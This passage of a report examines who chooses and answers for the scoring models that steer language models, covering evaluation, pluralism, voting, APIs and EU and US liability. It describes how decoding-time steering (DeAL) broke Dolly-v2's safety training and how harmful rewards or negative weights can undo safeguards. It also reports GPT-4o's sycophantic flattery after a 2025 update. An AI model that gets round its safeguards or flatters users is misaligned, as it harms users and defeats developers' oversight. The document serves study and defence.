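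5. **Use independent judges.** Apply the same rules as when setting the strength of steering, including a sample graded by people, and hide which system wrote each answer. Where possible, also measure something a program can check. Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, use three language models and three reward models as judges, partly chosen for their different base models. Find out why whenever the human raters disagree with the automatic judges.
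6. **Test under attack.** Azmat and colleagues measure how often a system complies with harmful requests, first in plain form and then with deliberate attempts to get past its safeguards. Count refusals of harmless requests as well.
7. **Measure speed at the expected load.** Record the time to the first word and to the complete answer, both for the typical request and for the slowest 5%. Record peak memory and GPU time per answer, with all models running.
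8. **Rehearse a change.** Replace one criterion in every system under comparison, and record the working hours and GPU-hours until each passes the tests again. If the criteria will rarely change, give this result little weight.
9. **Choose the simplest system that meets the rule.** Repeat steps 3 to 7 after any change of base model or scoring model, starting with a few hundred prompts to catch a bad pairing early.

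## Who chooses the scoring model and its weights

A test can show whether a system meets its criteria, but somebody first has to set those criteria by choosing the scoring model, the weight of each criterion and the strength of steering. The base model's developer, the deployer, the individual user, a community or a group that votes can make these choices. Users can also choose among competing suppliers. In practice, several of these parties share the decisions, and the base model's interface limits what anyone except its developer can do.

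### The developer

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a guide for programmers, describes classifiers that check for cyber and biological misuse while the model is writing. They can block a response, or pause it for several seconds while they review the text. OpenAI chooses and revises these classifiers, and warns that they sometimes interrupt legitimate work, particularly where defence and attack look alike at first.

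The argument for letting the developer choose the scoring model and its weights is that a poor choice would harm people outside the conversation. A user who wants to write malware has no reason to leave a malware filter on, and a deployer who competes for customers may not want to pay for one.

Central control is harder to defend when the criteria concern values. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) object that a few companies decide what counts as harmful or helpful, and that their decisions spread through every product built on their models. They argue that this favours the outlook of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and strengthens institutions that are already powerful. Their argument draws mostly on social theory, but the narrow range of values that Zhang and colleagues found in language models' answers gives it some empirical support.

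Peter and Devlin want to decentralise alignment through context, pluralism and participation. Context means stating whom a model is aligned to and for what purpose. In their example, no single set of criteria suits both a chatbot that advises voters and a video game character. Pluralism means keeping conflicting views instead of merging them into one set of principles. Participation means giving people power over the result, which consultation often fails to do. They cite a project that asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for Anthropic's models. Anthropic acknowledged that the public's principles overlapped little with its own, but adopted only one of the public's principles.

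A developer can reply that some rules have to hold in every product. That argument is convincing for rules about biological weapons, but much less so for rules about religion, politics or tone, where products can differ without endangering anyone else.

### What the annotators' labels stand for

Developers often point out that people outside the company labelled the training data. Whether this gives those people any say depends on what their labels are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

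| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a label provides | a guess at what the designers would decide | information about a fact, or about a community's views | a decision by someone entitled to make it |
| Who should annotate | people who can reproduce the designers' judgements | experts for facts, a representative sample for a community's views | a random or representative sample of the population |
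| Suitable quality check | the designers' own labels, or agreement between annotators | agreement between annotators for facts, but not for a community's views | a fair selection and procedure |
| When designers disagree | they can overrule the annotators | they must weigh the labels as evidence | the labels still bind them, within agreed limits |

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators judge a joke too offensive for a chatbot to tell. If the annotators' role is to extend the designers' judgement, designers who like the joke can discard the labels. If their role is to provide evidence of community standards, the reward model should learn the 60% figure instead of a plain "too offensive". If they have the authority to decide, a majority vote could settle the matter, although Coyne notes that majority rule needs a moral defence.

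How to interpret disagreement between annotators therefore depends on whose views they are meant to represent. Disagreement among InstructGPT's labellers is an error to reduce if they were applying OpenAI's judgement, but if they were representing the public, it is part of what their labels should record.

In Coyne's account, hired annotators have authority only if they are a representative group and the designers consent to be bound by their decisions. One objection is that annotators answer to the company that set up the process. Coyne replies that an institution can be bound by a body it created, as governments are by independent agencies. By this standard, the public consultation on Anthropic's principles gave Anthropic only evidence about public opinion, since the company remained free to reject the result.

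Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. For a medical chatbot, the deployer's staff could judge house style, doctors could judge accuracy, and a representative panel could decide how frankly the chatbot should discuss dying. This works better with separate scoring models than with a single overall reward, because each score can have its own source of legitimacy.

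### The deployer

The deployer usually knows the setting better than the developer does, which is a reason to let the deployer choose the scoring function. *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta et al., 2024) describes a system that accepts any function the deployer supplies, from a word limit to a reward model. The deployer can also keep the function private. A company with a scorer trained on confidential data would have to share it if the base model's developer did the fine-tuning, but not if the company applies it during decoding.

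DeAL takes the base model's k most likely next tokens, lets the model continue each one for up to a set number of tokens, and scores the longer text. It then picks the token with the highest value of

log π(text so far | prompt) + λ · h(text so far and continuation),

where h is the deployer's scoring function and λ the strength of steering. Looking ahead helps with the problem of scoring fragments, but it makes generation slower.

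In one test, the deployer's criterion was a ten-word limit on news summaries. Falcon-7B-instruct met the limit 16% of the time with a written instruction alone and 73% of the time with both the instruction and DeAL. With DeAL alone, it met the limit 44% of the time, and the share of faithful summaries fell from 79% to 48%, because the model's most likely tokens rarely led to a good short summary.

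Huang and colleagues trained small reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness, then varied the weight given to each. Human annotators judged MPT-7B-instruct's responses to a set of malicious questions and two sets of HH-RLHF prompts.

| Weight on harmlessness / helpfulness | Harmless, malicious questions | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Helpful, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 100% | 57% | 34% |
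| 0.5 / 0.5 | 77% | 57% | 48% |
| 0 / 1 | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| One reward model trained on both kinds of data | 100% | 67% | 67% |

Adjusting the weights controls the balance here, unlike in the Swiss-Knife experiment, but the single reward model beat the equal mixture in all three columns. A deployer who wants an adjustable balance may have to accept worse results than a well-chosen fixed balance would give, at least with a simple weighted sum.

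The main worry is that a deployer can use the same freedom to remove safeguards. Huang and colleagues did this to a fine-tuned version of Dolly-v2-3B, breaking its safety training in all four examples they tried. They argued in 2024 that commercial models were not at risk because no provider gave outsiders full access to token scores. That is only a partial defence, since best-of-N with a harmful reward needs only finished text. A better defence is for the developer to run its own misuse filter on the output of the deployer's system. Steering can also strengthen safety. When an attacker added the opening words of a compliant answer, 73% of responses stayed harmless with DeAL, compared with 20% with a safety instruction.

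### What commercial interfaces allow

Anyone deploying a model they have access to can use best-of-N, but steering individual tokens requires the probabilities of several alternative tokens at each step. The main providers offer these probabilities inconsistently or not at all.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's models call Claude. The interface ignores requests for token probabilities and the setting that would make specific tokens more or less likely. It returns one response per request, so best-of-16 takes sixteen requests. Recent Claude models reject any temperature below 1, and the interface caps higher values at 1, so a deployer can't use temperature to vary the candidates.

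Whether OpenAI provides token probabilities depends on the model. Its API reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that newer reasoning models may not accept every parameter. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, wrote that no reasoning model had returned token probabilities since the first one, o1-preview. Later models returned some. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and all four returned the probability of the token they had chosen. When the developer asked for two or more alternatives, only GPT-5.1 supplied them, and the others returned a server error. Another developer later obtained 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but none from its smaller version.

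A rule like ARGS has to compare alternative tokens, so it cannot work from the probability of the chosen token alone. These tests cover GPT-5 models, so a deployer who wants to steer one of OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models should test that model directly.

The OpenAI-compatible interface for Google's Gemini does not yet support token probabilities, according to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The reply is not recent and doesn't cover Google's own interface.

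A deployer who needs dependable token-level steering has to run an open-weight model. With a closed model, the deployer can realistically use only best-of-N and a filter on finished text, while the model's developer can still use every decoding-time alignment method.

### The individual user

Personalized Alignment at Decoding-time, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, introduced, gives the choice to the individual. The user writes a preference, such as wanting expert but concise answers. A reward model converts this sentence into a list of weights w_p, which it applies to features φ of each possible next token:

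r(p, prefix, v) = w_p · φ(prefix, v).

The features are log-ratios between a tuned model and its untuned copy, and the program uses the reward to pick each token by the greedy ARGS rule. Only w_p changes when the preference changes, so one reward model can serve every user. The reward model also works with base models from other families.

During training, the reward model first learns general features while the weights stay fixed, then learns to convert preferences into weights while the features stay fixed.

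Chen and colleagues simulated users by attaching written preferences to prompts, and GPT-4 compared the results with the unsteered output of a Llama 3 model. When the preference was for one quality at a time (helpfulness, harmlessness or humour), PAD won 84% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 80% on another. Putting the preference in the base model's prompt won 78% and 75%. Prompting therefore gave most of the benefit without PAD's extra 17 gigabytes of memory or its two to three times longer generation. PAD also beat prompting on preferences for expert, informative or creative answers, which its training had not included.

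The argument for individual choice is that people differ and each person knows best what they want. PAD gives users only limited control, because they choose a sentence and a network trained by the supplier converts it into 4,096 weights that nobody can interpret. A few named scores with adjustable weights would be less flexible but easier to check and correct.

A user's preferences can harm the user or other people. Someone may want help with harassment, or answers that always confirm what they already believe. Such cases call for limiting the user's choices without removing them entirely. For example, a system could let users adjust the level of detail and the tone but prevent them from setting the weight on harmlessness to zero.

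### Communities

Some values belong to groups, and a person may want an answer that reflects a religious tradition or a political movement without having to describe it. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) adds a set of small community models to a large language model. Each is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on texts from one community. The community models write comments on the user's question, and the large model uses them in one of three modes:

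- **Overton.** The large model summarises all the comments in one answer, to cover the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.
- **Steerable.** The user names a value or group. The large model picks the comment that best reflects it and bases the answer on that comment.
- **Distributional.** The large model computes the probability of each possible answer once for every comment. The program then averages these probabilities, using weights such as each community's share of the population.

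Suppose three communities make up 40%, 40% and 20% of a population, and their comments lead the large model to give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, respectively. The distributional mode answers "yes" with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.54.

Only the steerable mode resembles selection by a scoring model, with the large model acting as the judge. The Overton and steerable modes work through a text-only interface, while the distributional mode needs probabilities.

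The method improved all three kinds of pluralism. With Llama 2 13B, for example, the steered answer matched the most common answer of the named American group on 50.8% of survey questions, compared with 45.6% for the best alternative. The modular design also lets a deployer add a missing community without retraining the large model.

The researchers picked the communities, using six existing collections of news and social media from the political left, centre and right. This choice affected who benefited, with accuracy improving by 12.8% for groups defined by political party and by 8.9% on average across all kinds of group. Nobody asked the communities whether the collections represented them, and a collection of posts reflects the people who post most.

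A community could answer this objection by running its own model. Its members would choose the texts and decide how to handle disagreement among themselves, and they could withdraw the model. Peter and Devlin mention WikiBench, a project in which Wikipedia's community curates data and records the disagreement behind the final labels. Someone outside the communities would still have to set the weights of the distributional mode, because every community has an interest in a larger share.

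### Groups that need one answer

Communities can each have their own model, but sometimes a group has to agree on a single text. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, handles this as best-of-N with a separate scorer for each person and a vote at the end. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with groups of about five people in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

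1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model writes candidate group statements based on all the opinions.
3. A personalised reward model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats this to produce several statements. The people rank these themselves, and the same rule picks the group's winner.
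6. Each person writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to write new statements, and the group votes again.

The number of candidates varies between accounts. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) reports that the model drew 16 candidates for each statement and showed the group four statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 as an example.

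The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. Suppose two people rank three statements A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. Statement B has only one first-place vote, but it wins because it beats both A and C by three to two. If the majorities form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest victory. Near-identical statements don't split the vote, which is useful when one language model writes them all.

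Ranking also avoids a weakness of adding up scores, which requires treating one person's strong preference as comparable with another's and lets people gain influence by exaggerating. The choice of rule still affects who gets their way. An earlier version of the system was tested with rules ranging from counting everyone equally to considering only the least satisfied person. Tessler and colleagues regard this choice as an advantage because the rule is a visible setting that people can debate.

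The studies had 5,734 participants in total, but the best-known result comes from 439 of them, in 75 groups. One member of each group acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement in 56% of comparisons and the mediator's in 44%. The mediators had training and a bonus for success, but they were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words compared with 105, though participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

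In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. Views within groups also moved closer together after people used the machine, but not after they only exchanged opinions. When Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the strong endorsement. The first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minority views more than a proportional share.

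*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for agreement may conflict with deliberation, in which people are supposed to reason freely and may end up disagreeing. The review also describes Palomo Hernández's objection that the target, the training data and the voting rule each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Another concern is that the machine infers preferences it could have asked people for, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes.

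The defence is that predictions only produce the shortlist, which people then rank themselves, and they can object in writing. This addresses the concern about inferred preferences better than the objection to seeking consensus, because participants can't choose to report a disagreement instead of a joint statement. *Habermolt* (2026), a successor, lets each person's AI agent propose a statement when an important position is missing, so one central model no longer writes all the statements. However, the agents also rank the statements, so people no longer vote on them directly.

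### Competition among suppliers

Users who could switch freely between suppliers might not need any supplier to share their values. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, prove a result of this kind for providers of whole AI models. Each provider wants users to act in certain ways, as a drug company might want its chatbot to recommend its own products. The providers first commit to how their models will converse. Each user then picks a provider, talks to its model and acts on the conversation.

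The theorem's condition is that, for each user, some mixture of the providers' interests in that user, with no negative weights, adds up to the user's own interest. Suppose one provider cares about a patient's health plus sales of drug A, while its rival cares about the patient's health minus sales of drug A. The average of the two is the patient's health, so the condition holds. If both providers profit from drug A, every mixture includes its sales, and the condition fails.

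When the condition holds and providers can offer each user a different model, every user does about as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned provider that has only the information all providers share. In an equilibrium, no provider gains by changing its model while the others keep theirs. The result holds because, if a user were doing worse, at least one provider with a positive weight in the mixture would also gain from the better outcome and could win the user by offering it.

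The result fails if each provider must offer the same model to everyone. A provider may then withhold information from all users to stop some of them from acting against its interests, and Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which users learn almost nothing useful from the models. They prove guarantees for this case only under stronger conditions, including that the relevant providers' interests be mixtures of their users' interests.

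The theorem assumes that users know how each available model behaves, pick the best one for their purposes, ask it the right questions and draw the right conclusions. Collina and colleagues argue that people can learn how models behave by trying them, because providers retrain them slowly. They also tested their conditions on survey data, with language models as providers and demographic groups as users. Mixtures of the models' utilities approximated the groups' utilities fairly well, and the approximation improved as the number of models grew. But a language model's survey answers are a poor guide to its owner's commercial interests.

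The paper doesn't apply the theorem to suppliers of scoring models, and there are reasons to doubt that it would hold for them. Users would struggle to pick the best scorer, because even a reward model's measured accuracy often fails to predict how well it guides generation. The suppliers' errors may also be too similar to cancel out, since many leading reward models are closely related. And an open reward model is the same for everyone who downloads it, which resembles the case where the basic guarantee fails.

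### The experience of social media middleware

In 2020, a Stanford working group led by Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware" for social media, independent software that sits between a platform and its users and controls what they see. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) describes services that check facts, filter abuse or offer a different news feed. Users would choose among competing providers and could combine several. A third-party scoring model would play the same role for a chatbot, but it would select from text the chatbot could write instead of posts people have written.

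Middleware on the largest platforms depends on the platforms' permission. Hogg and colleagues report that by the end of 2024 most of these platforms had not embraced it, and X, formerly Twitter, had become less open. They saw better prospects on networks designed for outside services, such as Bluesky and Mastodon, and in the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which requires some large platforms to work with other services. They had no settled answer for how middleware providers would earn money.

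Anyone can publish a reward model, but its users can't use it to guide a closed model's choice of tokens unless the provider supplies token probabilities, and the provider can withdraw them in the next version. A market in scoring models for closed systems would need a stable interface, and perhaps a legal duty to provide one. A less demanding arrangement would let an outside scoring model choose among several finished responses, without the provider having to reveal any probabilities.

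The risks of middleware also apply. Hogg and colleagues warn that user-selected filters could deepen polarisation, entrench echo chambers, weaken shared norms and expose private data to more companies. Scoring every draft answer would involve processing some very personal conversations.

### Bounds on personalisation and pluralism

*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) is a Swiftian satire that attacks the idea that matching people's values is enough. It describes an invented company whose AI selects people to be ground into food. The company adapts the selection to the values of 32 communities and reports success because each group dies at the rate its community prefers. Customers can choose a "Dignity-First" template, and victims have ten seconds to appeal.

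In a note, Hong and colleagues state the serious point of their satire, that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough if it allows systems to do harm. A measure of agreement with a community can't show whether the system should exist, or whether the people it affects had any say. The distributional mode of Modular Pluralism, for example, would reproduce a majority's hostility to a minority as accurately as any other opinion. The satire shows that pluralism needs limits that don't come from the preferences being modelled, though it doesn't show that adapting tone or perspective is harmful.

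Researchers have begun to discuss such limits for individuals. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, for instance, published an article in 2024 on the benefits, risks and bounds of personalised alignment. In a system with separate scoring models, a builder can divide control as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it | How the system enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that nobody may obtain | lawmakers and the developer | a hard filter outside the weighted sum |
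| Available criteria and the range of each weight | the deployer, with the people affected | fixed minimum and maximum weights |
| Balance within those ranges | the user or the user's community | adjustable weights, with a visible default |
| One text for a whole group | the group's members | a voting rule chosen in advance |

The choice of minimum weights affects both safety and helpfulness. In the DeAL experiment, a user with full control over the weights could have lowered the share of harmless answers to malicious questions from 100% to 20%. With a minimum weight of 0.75 on harmlessness, the share would have stayed at 100%, but the user could have raised helpfulness only from 23% to 34%. A hard filter might allow a wider range, because it can stop harmful answers without penalising harmless ones. Negative weights should never be available, because a negative weight on a safety model steers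 decoding towards harmful output.

Somebody still has to set the bounds, which revives the disagreement about developers' power. Coyne's evidence model suits limits where experts can establish the facts, such as those on dangerous chemistry. The authority model is a better fit for contested limits, such as how far a chatbot may adapt its account of a religious conflict to the reader. It would require a representative panel and a supplier that commits, before the panel meets, to carrying out its decision.

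## Who is accountable for a scoring model's judgements

A steered system will sometimes return a harmful answer, however carefully people choose the scoring models and set the weights. Whoever is accountable for that answer has to explain why the system chose it, correct the fault and bear the consequences, for example by paying compensation. When different organisations make the parts of a system, these duties can be split between them or fall to none of them.

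### Many hands

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or regulator, to which the actor must answer. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* ("Who is to blame when algorithms err?", 2022) stresses that the relationship includes possible consequences for the actor. By this definition, a company that publishes a frank explanation but faces no consequences is only partly accountable. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites a review by Wieringa, which found that several actors have to explain and justify what they did at different stages of an algorithmic system's life.

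Suppose four organisations supply a chatbot's base model, its reward model, the preference data and the weights on the scoring criteria. The deployer set the weights and can change them within minutes. It also receives the complaints, but it can't explain a score that depends on someone else's training data. The reward model's supplier can retrain the model but doesn't see the conversations. The labelling company knows who the annotators were and what instructions they had, but may never hear that anything went wrong.

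*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes the problem of "many hands", the difficulty of locating blame when many people contribute to an outcome. Machine learning makes the problem worse because different people handle each stage, from data to monitoring, and because developers reuse general-purpose components for narrow tasks that their makers did not plan for. For example, a deployer might use a reward model trained on everyday chat to judge medical advice.

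Cobbe, Veale and Singh applied similar reasoning to organisations in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). Each organisation has an "accountability horizon", beyond which it can't see what others in the chain are doing. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, the standing instructions that several organisations can add to one chatbot. Each organisation sees only its own instructions, but the combination determines the output. Scoring models can combine in the same way when a developer runs its own classifiers on a model that a deployer also steers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented few of the actual relationships between these organisations, which leaves outsiders with little information.

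### Replaying a harmful choice

If the deployer has kept the candidates and scores, an investigator can rerun a choice, changing one part at a time. In an invented case, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that draws three candidate answers and returns the one with the highest weighted sum of helpfulness and safety scores. The two scorers come from different suppliers, and the pharmacy set the weights at 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety. A customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding.

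| Candidate | Helpfulness | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning: avoid ibuprofen and ask the pharmacist for an alternative | 6 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Reassurance: a normal dose is fine | 9 | 4 | 7.0 |
| Refusal: the chatbot can't give medical advice | 2 | 9 | 4.8 |

The system returns the reassurance, which leads by 0.2 points. The investigator then replays the choice.

| Change | Answer returned |
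|---|---|
| Remove the helpfulness scorer | refusal |
| Remove the safety scorer | reassurance |
| Set both weights to 0.5 | warning |
| Lower the reassurance's safety score from 4 to 1 | warning |
| Reject every candidate with a safety score below 5 | warning |

The safety scorer may be at fault even though removing it doesn't change which answer is chosen. Its purpose was to stop answers like this one, and the warning would have been chosen if the safety scorer had given the reassurance less than 3.5. Removing a scorer shows how much it contributed to the choice, but not whether it should have contributed more. The investigator therefore also needs a competent judge, in this case a pharmacist, to say what the scores should have been.

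The harmful choice required both the overly high safety score and the high weight on helpfulness. With the recorded scores, the warning would have been chosen at any helpfulness weight between 0.20 and 0.57. The safety scorer's supplier can therefore correctly say that equal weights would have prevented the harm, and the pharmacy can correctly say that an accurate score would have prevented it. Replay can show which changes would have produced a different answer, but deciding who should have made them requires something else, such as a contract or a law.

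Soft best-of-N samples its output, which complicates the analysis. With β = 1, the system would return the reassurance 52% of the time and the warning 42% of the time. Equal weights would still produce the reassurance 33% of the time. An investigator who replayed the case once with equal weights could easily get the warning and conclude that the new weights had solved the problem. The investigator should calculate the probabilities or repeat the draw with many random seeds.

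### The decision record

For each request, a deployer who wants to be able to replay choices has to store:

- the prompt, any standing instructions, and every candidate, including the rejected ones
- each scorer's raw scores, and any normalised or calibrated values that the program used
- the exact versions of the base model, scoring models and selection program, with checksums for downloaded files
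- the weights, the number of candidates, the steering strength and any filter thresholds, with the name of whoever approved them
- the random seed and the result of any random draw

The candidates take up little space. Sixteen answers of 500 tokens come to about 32 kilobytes, so a service that gives 1,000 answers a day would store about 32 megabytes of text daily. Token-level methods produce more scores. ARGS with ten candidates per token computes 5,000 for one 500-token answer. Storing the seed instead of the candidates is risky, because a provider can withdraw a model and the same program can give slightly different results on different hardware.

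These records are sensitive. The pharmacy's records would contain customers' health questions and drafts that the system rejected for good reason. The deployer should restrict access to the records and delete them after a fixed period.

Even a complete record can't show why the safety scorer gave the reassurance a 4. To find out, the supplier would have to examine the scorer's training data, or an auditor would have to score similar texts. The record also doesn't show how often the base model writes such reassurances, but a few hundred fresh answers would give an estimate. With token-level steering, removing a scorer can change an early token and therefore everything after it, so the investigator has to generate new text to see the effect. If the base model's developer used the same scorer in training, switching it off at run time leaves that earlier influence in place. None of this establishes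 whether the customer took ibuprofen because of the answer.

*Accountability Capture* (2025) studies how record-keeping can reshape the oversight it is supposed to support. If the pharmacy has detailed records of scores and weights, its staff may look for every fault there and overlook an unrecorded decision that mattered more, such as launching the chatbot without having a pharmacist review its answers.

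### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Most of these duties fall on the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market. As of December 2026, companies don't yet have to meet them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, amended the rules and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

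Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 25*, a deployer or third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. It doesn't have to cooperate in this way if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

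It's unclear when a change of weights counts as a substantial modification. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a personnel department that uses the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights for job applicants and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. In Schnurr's analysis, much depends on whether the vendor foresaw such changes in its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The wider the range of weights a vendor assesses, the more of the work it takes on itself and the less it leaves to its customers.

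In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One vendor updates its patient risk scores, which makes another vendor's unchanged warning system less reliable. The update probably doesn't count as a substantial modification, because it falls under a plan for changes that the vendor declared in advance. An updated reward model could likewise make thresholds that a deployer had fitted to the old scores less reliable. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions in June 2026. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

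The Act also requires a third party that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on what information, access and help it will give. The 2026 amendment added the words "AI model", which makes it harder to argue that a separately supplied reward model falls outside the rule. It also made breaches of this duty, and of the original provider's duty to cooperate, punishable by fines. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Many open reward models come with Meta's Llama terms, which restrict some uses, and it's uncertain whether such a licence qualifies.

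General-purpose models have separate rules. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. A reward model that outputs only a number probably falls outside this definition, while one that writes explanations, such as R3, could fall within it if trained with enough computation. Someone who significantly changes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one, though the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as exceptional. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission judges case by case but generally presumes a change is significant when it takes more than a third of the original training computation.

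Training a scoring model takes far less computation than that threshold. Training an eight-billion-parameter reward model on 26 million pairs, with 1,000 tokens per response, takes about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. That is around 1% of the threshold for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Steering a model at run time uses no training computation, yet it can change behaviour drastically. Huang and colleagues, for example, used DeAL to get past Dolly's safety training. A test based on training computation would miss such a change, and it is untested whether regulators would treat steering as a modification of the model.

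### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability allows a person injured by a defective product to claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers only products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

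Under the EU's new product liability rules, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* add that software can be a component of another product. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from an association of privacy professionals, lists AI systems and intangible components among the products covered. A company that sells a defective reward model for use in a chatbot could therefore face a claim, and so could the chatbot's deployer.

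There are two main uncertainties. First, the directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies non-commercially, and it's debatable whether a company acts commercially when it gives away a reward model to attract customers for its paid services. Second, information is not a product, so the directive doesn't cover the content of an e-book, for example. The scorer's supplier could argue that false information, rather than a product, harmed the pharmacy's customer. The customer could reply that the selection software was defective because it rejected a correct warning. The decision record would be strong evidence for the customer, but the directive is too new for any court to have settled the point.

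### Google and the Character.AI lawsuit

The closest case in the United States, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns a supplier of underlying technology. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to its chatbots, killed himself in 2024. Former Google engineers had founded Character Technologies. In 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed Garcia's claim against Google as a component manufacturer to proceed.

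Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration caused the defect. The court held that Character Technologies' use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not make Google a component supplier. But Garcia also alleged that Google had built the original version of the underlying model and provided computing services without which the app could not exist. The court found these allegations sufficient. It contrasted the case with an earlier one in which the court found no substantial participation by a company that had helped design seats for Saturn cars.

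Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. The court found it plausible that Google had this knowledge, because its own researchers had warned about the dangers of its models, and that it gave substantial help, because it had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. Routine services that anyone can buy would not have counted as substantial help.

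At that stage, the court had to accept Garcia's allegations as true. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Google denied creating, designing or managing the app "or any component part of it". In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no court decided whether Google was a component manufacturer.

The order doesn't bind other courts, and applying it to a separately supplied scoring model is untested. A supplier that only publishes a reward model doesn't help integrate it, though it might still be liable if the model is defective. A supplier that adapts the model for one deployer and helps set the weights is closer to the role that Garcia attributed to Google. If that supplier's own tests also show that the model favours dangerous advice, a claimant has some evidence that the supplier knew about the problem.

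American defendants may also argue that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The Florida court was not prepared to accept this so early in the case. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, the court also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects in the app's design. A claimant could make the same argument about a defective selection rule.

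### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

A failure should be easier to explain when one company controls every part of the system. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what had gone wrong.

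The failure happened in training, where OpenAI used several reward signals to update the model. No scoring model was choosing among answers at run time, but combining scores caused the same kind of problem as in a steered system. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

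Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and the ratings signal scores the flattering answer three points above the candid one. The flattering answer wins once the ratings signal has more than a third of the primary signal's weight, even if nobody reduces the primary signal's weight.

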